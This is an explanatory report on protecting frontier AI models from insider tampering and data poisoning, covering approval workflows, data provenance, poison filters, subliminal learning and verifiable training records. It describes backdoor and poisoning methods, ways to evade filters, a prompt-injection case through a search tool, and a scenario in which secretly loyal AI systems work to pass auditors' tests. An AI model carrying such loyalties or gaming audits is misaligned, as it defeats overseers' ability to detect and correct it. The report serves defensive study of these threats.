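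In an insider-threat programme, security, personnel and legal staff work together to identify employees who may be committing theft or sabotage, or who are under pressure to do so. The programme usually includes background checks, monitoring of staff accounts, a confidential way for colleagues to raise concerns, and prompt removal of access when people leave. To catch tampering, analysts need to look for suspicious changes as well as large downloads. Warning signs include edits to data outside someone's usual work, two people repeatedly approving each other's changes, and emergency access used when there was no emergency.

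The threat of prosecution also deters insiders, but Banerjee and Aarne find American law uncertain here. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if the insider is working for a foreign government. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether it covers employees who subvert a model through access the company gave them. The doubt is greatest for executives, who have the widest authority.

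### A small fine-tuning job, from request to release

Suppose a senior executive asks for a small fine-tuning job because a large customer finds the company's model too wordy. The executive has 2,000 example conversations that should make it briefer. The job is cheap and the purpose is reasonable, so staff may approve it with little scrutiny. But its small size doesn't make it safe, because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the pre-training experiment described earlier.

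The table shows how a hypothetical careful company might handle the request. The executive can propose the job but has no permission to carry out any later step.

| Step | Who does it | What goes into the record | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The executive | Purpose, intended change in behaviour, source of the examples, starting checkpoint | The executive gives a false purpose, or claims the examples are too confidential to show |
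| Review | A data reviewer and someone from the team that maintains the behaviour specification | What each person read, any objections, a hash of the approved examples | Both reviewers collude, or both miss disguised poison |
| Run | A training engineer who cannot edit the examples | Code version, settings, hashes of the data used and of the new checkpoint | The engineer and a storage administrator switch the data and falsify the record |
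| Test | An evaluation team outside the executive's chain of command | Tests run, and results compared with the starting checkpoint | The testers don't know the trigger, or the executive shortens the deadline and they drop tests |
| Sign | Two key-holders from different departments | Both signatures, attached to the full record | Both key-holders sign a model that skipped the earlier steps |
| Release | A deployment engineer, while someone else confirms that the running model is the signed one | Time, servers and customers affected | Someone uses emergency access to avoid the checks |

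A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does, so the release software can confirm that the job used the examples the reviewers approved. The rest of the record builds on a proposal by Banerjee and Aarne, who want logs to show who approved a deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. They also want someone independent to check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint.

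The damage two colluding people can do depends on their roles. If both reviewers are dishonest, the poisoned examples get a valid hash, and later hash checks confirm only that the examples haven't changed since. Testers might still notice something odd. Two dishonest key-holders could do more damage by signing a model that someone trained elsewhere. The release software can prevent this by requiring the complete chain of earlier approvals as well as the two signatures.

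Someone who can change the approval process has more power than someone who only takes part in it. If an administrator can reduce the required approvals from two to one, an executive who wants to change the model needs help from only the administrator and one approver, and can bypass the second approver. A change to the rules, the list of approvers or the log should therefore need at least as many approvals as a change to the model.

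An executive may be able to get a change to a model approved without a conspiracy. They could say that a customer will leave on Friday unless the change is approved, and a reviewer's manager could then approve it in the reviewer's place. The log would show a full set of approvals and no sign of pressure. The log would be more useful if it also recorded refusals, substitute approvers and shortened deadlines, and if the executive could not delete those entries.

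The executive could also avoid the release process. Forethought points out that technical staff often fine-tune models during research, and any of these jobs could produce a model that acts against its specification. The executive could ask for the briefer model as an experiment, then use it privately or have it write training data for the next official model. A company can keep controls on experiments light if it limits how the resulting models are used. An experimental model should not write training data, grade answers or serve colleagues until it has gone through the same steps as a release.

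### Why executives are the hard case

Ordinary controls on insiders assume that someone above the insider wants to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne explain why this assumption fails at the top of a company. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews meant to check them. They may also be able to fire a reviewer who refuses to cooperate.

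Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for the danger of concentrated power without accountability. These cases show that executives sometimes deceive regulators and customers, but they are only indirect evidence that an executive would corrupt an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne also warn about junior engineers, who work directly with data and weights and attract less attention than executives.

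Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's April 2025 report that the problem at the top could become much worse. At present, a chief executive who wanted a secret loyalty in a major model would need a lot of technical work from staff, and somebody would probably notice. The report describes how automation could remove that obstacle:

1. The company replaces its researchers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction from management.
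2. The chief executive tells them to make the next model secretly loyal. This may not be illegal, so they comply.
3. That model builds the same loyalty into its successors, with little human oversight of the work.
4. The armed forces eventually buy systems descended from it. Their auditors have weaker AI than the company does, and the loyal systems can put great effort into passing the tests.

Forethought acknowledges that the argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. It also depends on whether people still do enough of the work to notice and object. A large fraud in an ordinary company usually needs employees who take part or keep quiet. If AI systems do the work and obey one person, separation of duties provides little protection, because that person controls all the agents giving approval. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to control different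 stages of development, even once AI can do all of it.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. Some safeguards, such as government oversight, are outside the leader's control. Others are harder to justify removing if they have a clear purpose and barely slow anyone down. Forethought also thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Its example is a leader who considers a coup only after an AI model without safety restrictions suggests one and supplies a plan with plausible deniability. Restricting access to such models might prevent the leader from ever considering it. This argument is plausible, but the restrictions would offer little protection against a leader who has already decided to act.

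### Which remedies would bind a chief executive

A safeguard constrains a chief executive if they cannot remove it alone. Even one they can remove alone may still help if removing it would alert other people.

Internal reviews and signatures can't by themselves constrain a chief executive, who can replace the key-holders or order an administrator to change the rule. But they do force the executive to involve other people, who may refuse or report it. A company could also give one of the required keys to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a board committee. Forethought recommends strong, independent boards with oversight authority. A board can check the chief executive only if it has the power to remove them and its own sources of information. Even then, a founder who controls most of the votes may be able to replace the board.

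Outside approval is harder to override, because a chief executive can't cancel a law or rewrite a contract alone. Forethought suggests contracts between AI companies and governments that give each side a veto over particularly dangerous projects or deployments, and regulation that requires advance approval for some of them. However, outsiders can judge only what they know about, and they won't learn of a secret loyalty from a request for approval. A rule that covers only public releases also misses internal deployment, where Forethought expects the loyalty to spread.

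The government may not be a neutral judge either, since Forethought names heads of state among the people most likely to stage a coup. Forethought therefore wants information about AI projects shared with independent experts and legislators from all major parties, as well as executive branch officials.

If a company publishes the specification of intended behaviour, a chief executive who wants the written rules to favour them has to change those rules in public. But the company could still secretly train the model to behave differently, so Forethought asks companies to publish evidence of how well their models follow the specification. For military uses and AI research, it would have companies show the full specification to several outside parties and a redacted version to the public. Somebody also has to confirm that the published text is the one in use, as shown by the sentence missing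 from xAI's published prompts.

Protected reporting gives employees a secure way to report concerns without retaliation. It cannot block a change, and Forethought treats it as a failsafe for when other transparency measures fail. A chief executive can shut down an internal hotline but not a legally guaranteed channel to someone outside the company. Reporting still depends on a person having seen the problem, so it becomes less effective as AI systems replace staff.

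As a partial solution, Forethought proposes training AI systems to refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and configuring them to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A chief executive with an unrestricted version of the model could avoid the refusals, so Forethought suggests that companies either not train such versions or log their use and require several people to approve it.

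Forethought notes that laws are difficult to pass and remove, whereas company policies are easy to adopt and drop. Public commitments, industry standards and conditions on government funding are other ways to impose limits. A company that wants to bind its own chief executive soon could start by giving the board or an outsider one of the keys needed for release, because this needs no new law. The key-holder would need technical advice from people who do not report to the chief executive, since without it their signature would add little beyond a delay.

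### Secrecy, speed and concentrated power

Tighter security can concentrate power, as it does when a company splits up knowledge of its data filters. Banerjee and Aarne, who propose this split, acknowledge that it also makes staff less productive, which could lead to worse filters. Forethought is also concerned that leaders could cite security to demand exclusive access to the most capable models.

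A company can avoid much of this conflict by setting separate limits on reading and writing. Preventing theft requires limits on who can read sensitive material, while preventing tampering mainly requires limits on who can change it. The company can let hundreds of people read the behaviour specification, the system prompts and the log of changes, but let only a handful edit them. This takes little time from research and makes a secret change harder to hide, because any of those readers might notice it.

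The conflict is harder to avoid for weights and filter designs, because letting anyone read them is itself dangerous. The company can at least make sure that the people who see the whole pipeline do not all report to the same executive. Forethought similarly considers it worst for a single actor to have access to dangerous AI capabilities. It wants employees and auditors to have AI research capabilities too, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty that others lack the tools to detect.

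Each additional person with access is also someone a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers, which favours a small group, while Forethought worries more about company leaders, which favours a larger one. Giving access to a few people from separate parts of the company, at least one of whom reports to the board, seems a reasonable compromise.

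Approvals also slow research, and Forethought adds that some security measures could create legal risk. An executive would have a legitimate reason to abolish a rule that made researchers wait two days for every experiment, so a company should reserve the full approval process for changes that will reach a model in use.

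## Protect the training data and the filters that screen it

Approval rules don't stop someone from publishing a poisoned web page that ends up in a training set, or a contractor with permission to write example conversations from poisoning them. To defend against this, a company can record where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards, and run filters that look for poison. The records are fairly cheap to keep and hard to falsify, but they can't show that an item was clean when it arrived. Filters are supposed to fill that gap, but recent experiments give little reason to rely on them alone.

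### Record the data as it arrives

The US National Security Agency, two other American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe good record-keeping in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, but most of the procedure also suits a company that trains frontier models. With some detail from Banerjee and Aarne, it goes roughly like this:

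1. Software records the web address or supplier of each item and the time of collection.
2. It computes a hash of each item.
3. It puts the hashes in a list and hashes the list, and a named employee or system signs the result. One signature then covers every item.
4. The company keeps the data and the signed list under different administrators, so that nobody can rewrite both.

The hashes take up little space. A training set of 100 trillion tokens contains 100 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Hashes are commonly 32 bytes long, so storing one for each document would take 3.2 terabytes, less than 1% of the space the text needs.

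Hashes can also stop one kind of poisoning by outsiders. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who uses them has to download each page again. If a domain's owner lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and change the content at the listed addresses. The NSA estimates that control of enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. The list's compiler can publish a hash of each item so that users can discard anything that no longer matches. This also loses some good data, because pages change for innocent reasons too.

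Wikipedia has a different weakness, because it publishes copies of its text at known times, twice a month. An attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the damage. Earlier research estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites that research and puts the altered text at about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. This is well over 1,000 times the share of poisoned data that worked on the largest model in the paper's own experiment. The NSA suggests copying pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Only Wikipedia can do either, so a developer has to look for copies that a trusted party has checked.

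A general web crawl has no curator and no earlier approved version, so developers have no trusted hash to check it against. The NSA proposes trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. This would discard a lot of rare material, and the Pravda network, with about 150 websites, could defeat a simple count of sites. The NSA also advises organisations that can't make proper checks to avoid crawled data, but frontier developers depend on it.

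### Keep the stored data from changing silently

Once the data has arrived, the company also has to protect it from its own staff and software. The NSA recommends an append-only database, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone overwrite old ones. An engineer who strips the adverts from a page adds the cleaned version as a new, signed entry, and the original stays. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest drives that allow only one write to each location, copies in separate places, and regular re-hashing. An insider who wants to alter a document then has to alter every copy and the signed list.

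Just before training, software should verify the database's signature. The NSA tells companies to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. Delaying a large run is expensive, so staff will be tempted to treat a failed check as a technical fault. A company should decide in advance who may overrule the check.

Before training on the data, the company removes duplicates, corrects errors and converts text into tokens, and each of these steps changes the data's hash. For each step, the log therefore needs to include the hash of the input, the version and settings of the code, and the hash of the output. An investigator can then rerun the step on a separate machine and compare the results. This would help detect a compromised software package that silently alters training data, a danger that the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*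 (2025) describes.

The Coalition for Secure AI also wants a cryptographic record of the mixture weights, the proportions in which training draws on different sources. In its example, 80% comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who raised the forum share to 15% would triple the model's exposure to any poison in the forum data, and checking each document against its hash would not reveal the change.

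All these records begin when the company first receives the data. If someone poisons a web page in February and the company's crawler collects it in March, a hash that still matches in December shows only that the company's copy hasn't changed since March.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source and time | Which site or supplier an item came from, and when | Who really wrote it, and why |
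| Hash and signature | The item has not changed since the company recorded it | Whether it was clean on arrival |
| Transformation log | Which code changed the item, and how | Whether that code was harmless |
| Mixture weights | How heavily training drew on each source | Whether the source was safe |
| Label on synthetic data | Which model wrote the item, and under what instructions | Whether that model had a hidden trait |
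| Supplier's certificate | What the supplier promised | Poison the supplier didn't know about |

Good records are most useful after someone finds poisoned data. The company can pull out everything else from the same site or supplier and list the models that trained on it. Tracing a model's bad behaviour back to the samples that caused it is much harder. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem, though they think it is easier than general filtering because there may be few catastrophic behaviours to search for.

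### Check suppliers and label synthetic data

Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate them. NSA advises buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset is free from known compromised data, but a supplier could honestly sign one for a dataset containing poisoned data that no one has identified yet. Banerjee and Aarne would like suppliers to provide an auditable chain of custody, but say the methods need more research. For now, a buyer can at least require a signature on each delivery and ask who wrote the examples and with what tools.

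The tools matter because text written by an AI model can pass on traits that a reader wouldn't notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and repeat it with open models. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. A filter that looks for meaning can't catch this, since the numbers don't mention cats.

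Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. It was weaker when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, against 8.9% before any training. However, they worked mainly with two small models. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models, and it is unclear whether the explanation covers those because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

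Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample, because subliminal learning seemed to work only between models built from the same base. The record should also include the exact checkpoint and the full instructions. In these experiments, the teacher was an ordinary model whose system prompt supplied the trait, so the model's name alone would not reveal the problem.

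Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, also try to block hidden traits during training. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait and limit how far training can push the student along it. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. The method requires the company to know which trait to look for.

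Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They reason that a teacher's hidden trait will change the student's weights in the same way whatever the data is about, while the effects of learning each task will vary. Comparing the weight changes from several varied datasets therefore isolates the trait. Researchers can then amplify it to identify it, or subtract it. The method recovered animal preferences that nobody had specified in advance. It requires knowing which teacher produced each dataset, and this is another reason to label synthetic samples.

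These methods don't yet cover everything a teacher might pass on. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of traits carried by the part of a model that handles its vocabulary. For conditional behaviour carried elsewhere in the network, which is closer to a backdoor, it relies on provenance and governance instead. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studies more complex hidden behaviour, such as writing code that cheats on tests. It judges each defence by how much of the trait the student picks up and how much skill it keeps. Measuring both is sensible because discarding the data would block every trait, but the student would also lose the skills it could have learned from that data.

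### How few documents it takes

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran the experiment behind the figure of 250 documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. In the largest models' training data, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

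Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

This undercuts some of the NSA's advice from five months earlier, which was to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. In these experiments, mixing in more clean data did little, though further training on clean data alone slowly weakened one backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, so they have not shown a complete attack on a finished product.

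Even an imperfect filter might have stopped this attack. The researchers did not filter the training data, but a filter that caught 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, which was too few to work. Gibberish is also fairly easy to spot, so ordinary quality checks might have caught this particular poison.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post that Pliny co-wrote, so the main evidence is Pliny's own claim. They cite no confirmation from DeepSeek or an independent group.

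A chatbot with a search tool can also read planted text while answering, without having trained on it. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* covers a similar claim by Pliny about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Pliny said this trick used the model's search tool to feed it instructions he had put online months before. This is prompt injection, which leaves the weights unchanged, and no filter on training data would prevent it.

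DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a tester can rule out live search by running the model offline. To show that the repositories were responsible, someone would also need to find the planted text in the training data, or train a comparable model without it and check whether the weakness disappears. The claim is plausible, especially given the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but still unconfirmed.

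### Poison that looks harmless

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) extended subliminal learning to ordinary questions and answers. A teacher model wrote short answers to everyday requests under a hidden instruction to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed answers that referred to the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining data looked as if it was meant to teach a model to answer briefly, but models trained on it still came to favour the target.

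The preference for Reagan also passed between unrelated models. The team trained several models on data written by Gemma 3, a Google model, and asked them to name their favourites. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers and Llama 3.1 8B in 74%. Gemma 4, the model most closely related to Gemma 3, named him in only 6%. Models trained on clean data never did. A company therefore can't assume that synthetic data is safe just because it came from a different family of models.

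Draganov and colleagues tested filters that a real company might use and others that were unrealistically strong, such as an AI judge given a full description of the attack and its target. None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned samples, and they flagged clean data at similar rates. A classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped only one of four attacks.

Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better, though unevenly. In GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. The researchers call the reductions marginal, which understates the drop for Reagan, though 24% is still far from zero.

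Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poison, which makes the attack look stronger than it would be in a mixed set. The team also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poison. Unlike the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, this attack depended on the proportion of poison. For example, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few hundred such samples would therefore probably do little in a huge pre-training set. The greater danger is a fine-tuning set that comes mostly from one supplier or one model. A company can reduce that danger by limiting the share of data from any single source, and NSA's advice to add clean data also makes sense here.

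Inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, are difficult to filter for another reason. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a model can learn both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from its training data, so neither has to appear in that data. In one case, training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. A filter that checks each fact separately may pass them all, because the harm comes from training on them together.

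Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two datasets from that work. An AI judge that had a description of the attack caught every poisoned sample in both. A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught every poisoned sample in the Hitler dataset but none in the one about Israeli dishes. So filters can catch inductive backdoors when the defender knows what to look for, but a real company usually won't know.

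### What a 99.9% filter would achieve

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poison an attacker would have to supply if a filter caught 99.9% of it. They start with the 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens. Since only one poisoned token in 1,000 would get through, the attacker would have to supply 287.5 million. The table extends their calculation, using a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

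| Poison caught | Tokens the attacker needs | Documents | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28.75 million | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287.5 million | 250,000 | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.875 billion | 2.5 million | 0.0029% |

Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the 99.9% figure to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the training data. The share is tiny either way, but 250,000 documents is a lot for one person to write and publish. A state would find it easier, since the Pravda network has produced millions of articles. A filter this good would probably stop many amateurs and make poisoning harder for everyone else.

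The calculation assumes that the filter never removes good text. If it wrongly flags 1% of good text, it discards about 1 trillion good tokens along with the 287 million tokens of poison it catches, so only about 0.03% of what it flags is poison. People couldn't sort through this by hand. At 1,000 tokens per document, the flagged text would amount to about a billion documents, and reading one a minute would take more than 8,000 people a year of full-time work.

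Losing 1% of the data might be tolerable if the loss were spread evenly, but filters tend to pick out unusual material. The word-frequency filter in the study by Draganov and colleagues, for example, flagged code formatting. A 1% rate is also optimistic, since two of the study's filters wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data.

A company could waste less good text by discarding only what two different filters both flag. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of good text, and their mistakes are unrelated, the loss falls from 1 trillion tokens to 10 billion. Poison then makes up nearly 3% of what the company discards. But poison now gets through if either filter misses it. If each filter catches 99.9% of poison, about 500 of the attacker's 250,000 documents would get through, instead of 250 with one filter.

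The calculation also extrapolates from 13 billion parameters to 5 trillion, and larger models might need more or fewer poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues do not establish whether teaching a model more complex behaviour than producing gibberish takes more documents.

It also assumes that each document has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through. Documents written for the same attack tend to be alike, so a filter is more likely to catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. A filter might average 99.9% because it catches all of 999 kinds of poison and none of another. An attacker who finds that kind needs only 250 documents. But the similarity also makes a crude attack easier to catch, because software that removes duplicates would detect 250,000 near-copies.

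Finally, the calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know how the filter works. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test documents in private and publish only those that pass. The 99.9% catch rate would then offer no protection, and the attacker would again need only 250 documents.

### Protect the filters

Filters therefore need the same protection as other sensitive code. Besides splitting up knowledge of the design, a company can limit who may run documents through the filter and how often. It should also be careful about telling suppliers exactly which samples failed, because a dishonest employee at a supplier can use that information to work out the filter's rules by trial and error.

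Keeping a filter's design secret can conflict with requests for openness. The NSA calls the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and wants developers to give evidence that their methods work. A company can meet much of this request by having an outside tester publish the filter's catch and false-positive rates without revealing its design.

Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to sabotage a filter. An attacker can replace it with a less accurate one, or interfere with its development so that it never becomes accurate. Hashing the approved filter and checking the hash before each use will reveal a replacement, but not a filter that was inaccurate from the start, for example because someone poisoned its training data. The filter's training data therefore needs the same records as the main model's. Before approving a change to the filter, staff can run the new version on a fixed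 set of documents to see which ones it classifies differently.

Canaries are samples planted to test whether the filter is still working in normal use. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples and investigating if any get through. Harmless imitations are safer, because a real malicious sample would poison the training set if it were missed. A separate program can remove every canary by its hash before training begins. The people who maintain the filter shouldn't know which items are canaries, or a saboteur could install a filter that catches the canaries and little else.

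A canary tests the filter only against the kind of poison it imitates. The filters that missed at least 94% of Phantom Transfer samples had caught every sample of a conventional backdoor, so canaries based on old attacks would have made them look perfect. A company should add new kinds of canary as researchers publish new attacks, and plant enough canaries to support any catch rate it claims.

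## Record how the model was trained and check which model is running

Filters and data records protect the training data, but someone can still change the model later. An intruder could edit a saved checkpoint between two stages, add an undeclared batch of data to the run, or load different weights onto the servers after release. To catch changes during training, a developer can keep a signed record of the run and let auditors repeat parts of it. After release, the developer can check that the model's answers come from the approved weights.

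### A signed chain from data to released weights

The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams usually handle pre-training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that models are kept in separate storage between these stages. If the storage permissions are loose or nobody signs the files, an insider could alter the weights there, and every product built on them would inherit the change.

Software companies have a similar problem with programs assembled from thousands of outside parts. They fix the exact version of each part, record how they built the program, and sign the result. Applied to a model, the same approach could work like this:

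1. Staff sign a manifest, which lists everything that goes into the run. It includes hashes of the data, the mixture of sources, the training code, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices).
2. A build server assembles the training program from reviewed code. It accepts outside software only in fixed versions with matching hashes, and it signs the finished program.
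3. The training cluster checks both signatures before it starts.
4. At each checkpoint, software hashes the weights and writes a record containing that hash, the step number, the position in the data and the hash of the previous record. A separate service signs the record.
5. Before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning begins, software verifies the signature on the checkpoint. The new stage gets its own manifest.
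6. If engineers compress the weights to make them cheaper to serve, the hash changes, so they record the conversion as another step.
7. The people who approve the release sign the final weights together with the hash of the last record.

Because each entry contains the hash of the one before it, anyone who changes an old entry has to rewrite every later entry and get new signatures. If the company also gives the latest hash to an outsider every day, a rewritten history won't match the hashes the outsider holds.

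The Coalition for Secure AI recommends the manifest, the fixed software versions and the signature check between stages. Banerjee and Aarne propose running automated tests at every checkpoint and adding the results to its signed record, so that investigators could narrow down when a change in behaviour first appeared.

A software package with a matching hash can still be harmful. The Coalition warns that precompiled code for AI chips may already be compromised, and that altered source code could build a backdoor into the model's structure. It suggests recording which software functions a normal training run calls, so that an unexpected call to the network or file system stands out.

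Most models also depend on several earlier models. A company may start from an older checkpoint, train on text that another model wrote, and score answers with a third. The Coalition wants developers to document the earlier checkpoints and separately trained models used in training, and whatever was used to make them. A company that later finds a backdoor in one model can then list every model that was made using it, directly or indirectly.

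An intruder with the signing key can alter a checkpoint and sign it, so the key shouldn't be kept on the training cluster. Even if the key is safe, a signature doesn't show that the declared data and code produced the weights in the checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne explain that this is hard to establish during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed reference hash to compare them with.

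### Why training doesn't repeat exactly

An auditor could check the record by repeating the training and comparing the weights. A similar check works for some ordinary software, where building the same source code produces an identical file every time. It usually fails for AI training because small differences in rounding between runs lead to different weights.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In an example from *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a computer using the common 32-bit number format calculates (100,000,000 + 0.000001) − 100,000,000 as zero, because the tiny number disappears when added to the large one. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 0.000001. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split a long sum into parts and often add the partial results in whatever order they finish, so the last digits vary between runs. These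 differences build up, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two runs with the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models.

Many software packages have a deterministic mode that makes a computation repeatable on one machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains why that isn't enough for an auditor with different hardware. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Two kinds of chip can produce different random numbers from the same seed, and changing the number of GPUs usually changes the order of the training data.

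If untampered training runs can produce different weights, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. The auditor has to accept weights that are close enough, and a small malicious change may fit within that tolerance.

### Earlier proposals for proving how a model was trained

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, mainly so that a developer could prove it had done the work of training a model. The developer keeps checkpoints, the data used between them and the training settings. A verifier reruns selected stretches of the training and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones. This makes it harder to invent a training history, but researchers later found ways to forge such records.

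Proof-of-training-data, from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, focuses on which data the model was trained on. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it cannot choose a convenient data order afterwards. The verifier also tests whether a checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it supposedly saw most recently, because models briefly show this effect after training on a text. If the effect is missing, the record is suspect.

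Both methods give statistical evidence, so they are more useful against large lies than small ones. A developer that secretly replaced half its training data would have trouble passing either check. Donaghy and colleagues argue that the methods could miss a backdoor, because an attacker can plant one with very few samples.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, is meant to help governments enforce rules on large training runs, even when a company hides a run altogether. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough information to show inspectors which declared run had produced those weights. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. The same system could expose tampering through a fine-tuning run that the company's own log leaves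 out. It would need new chip firmware and a reliable count of chips, and it might miss a small run on a few untracked chips. Banerjee and Aarne cite the proposal when they recommend research into repeatable training runs that outsiders can audit.

### Progress on exact replay

Exact replay would remove the need for a tolerance, and it has become much more practical since 2025. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say that companies increasingly treat deterministic training as standard practice, largely because it helps them find faults. In a widely used version of attention, a central operation in these models, determinism can slow the backward pass (which works out how to adjust the weights) by up to 37.9%. Their scheduling method sped up that pass by up to 1.28 times, recovering part of the loss. They say that most other operations can be made deterministic with little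 overhead.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. An auditor with the same hardware and software should then be able to repeat part of the training run exactly.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model trains on answers it has written itself, so one small difference in an answer changes everything after it. Many companies use separate software for writing the answers and for training, and the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make those probabilities identical to the last bit, even when the two programs spread the model over different numbers of GPUs.

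*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) follows a related line of work. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, but this reduced the system's speed by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, cut the loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went furthest with pre-training. They trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens using 48 GPUs. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip, fixes the rounding rules and generates random numbers that depend only on the seed and the position. They published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. An auditor can replay any of the 80,957 steps on a single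 device, including an ordinary computer processor, and should get exactly the same bits. The team got some practical confirmation of this when it restarted training from earlier checkpoints several times after faults and compared the hashes of the repeated steps.

One GPU would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about two and a half years to replay the whole run, judging by the speed of the team's eight-GPU machines. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to certify different steps. They say the run's final hash "definitively proves" how they trained the model, but this is true only once auditors have replayed every step. The auditors also depend on Gensyn's own mathematical library, and a flaw or backdoor in it would produce the same result in training and in the audit.

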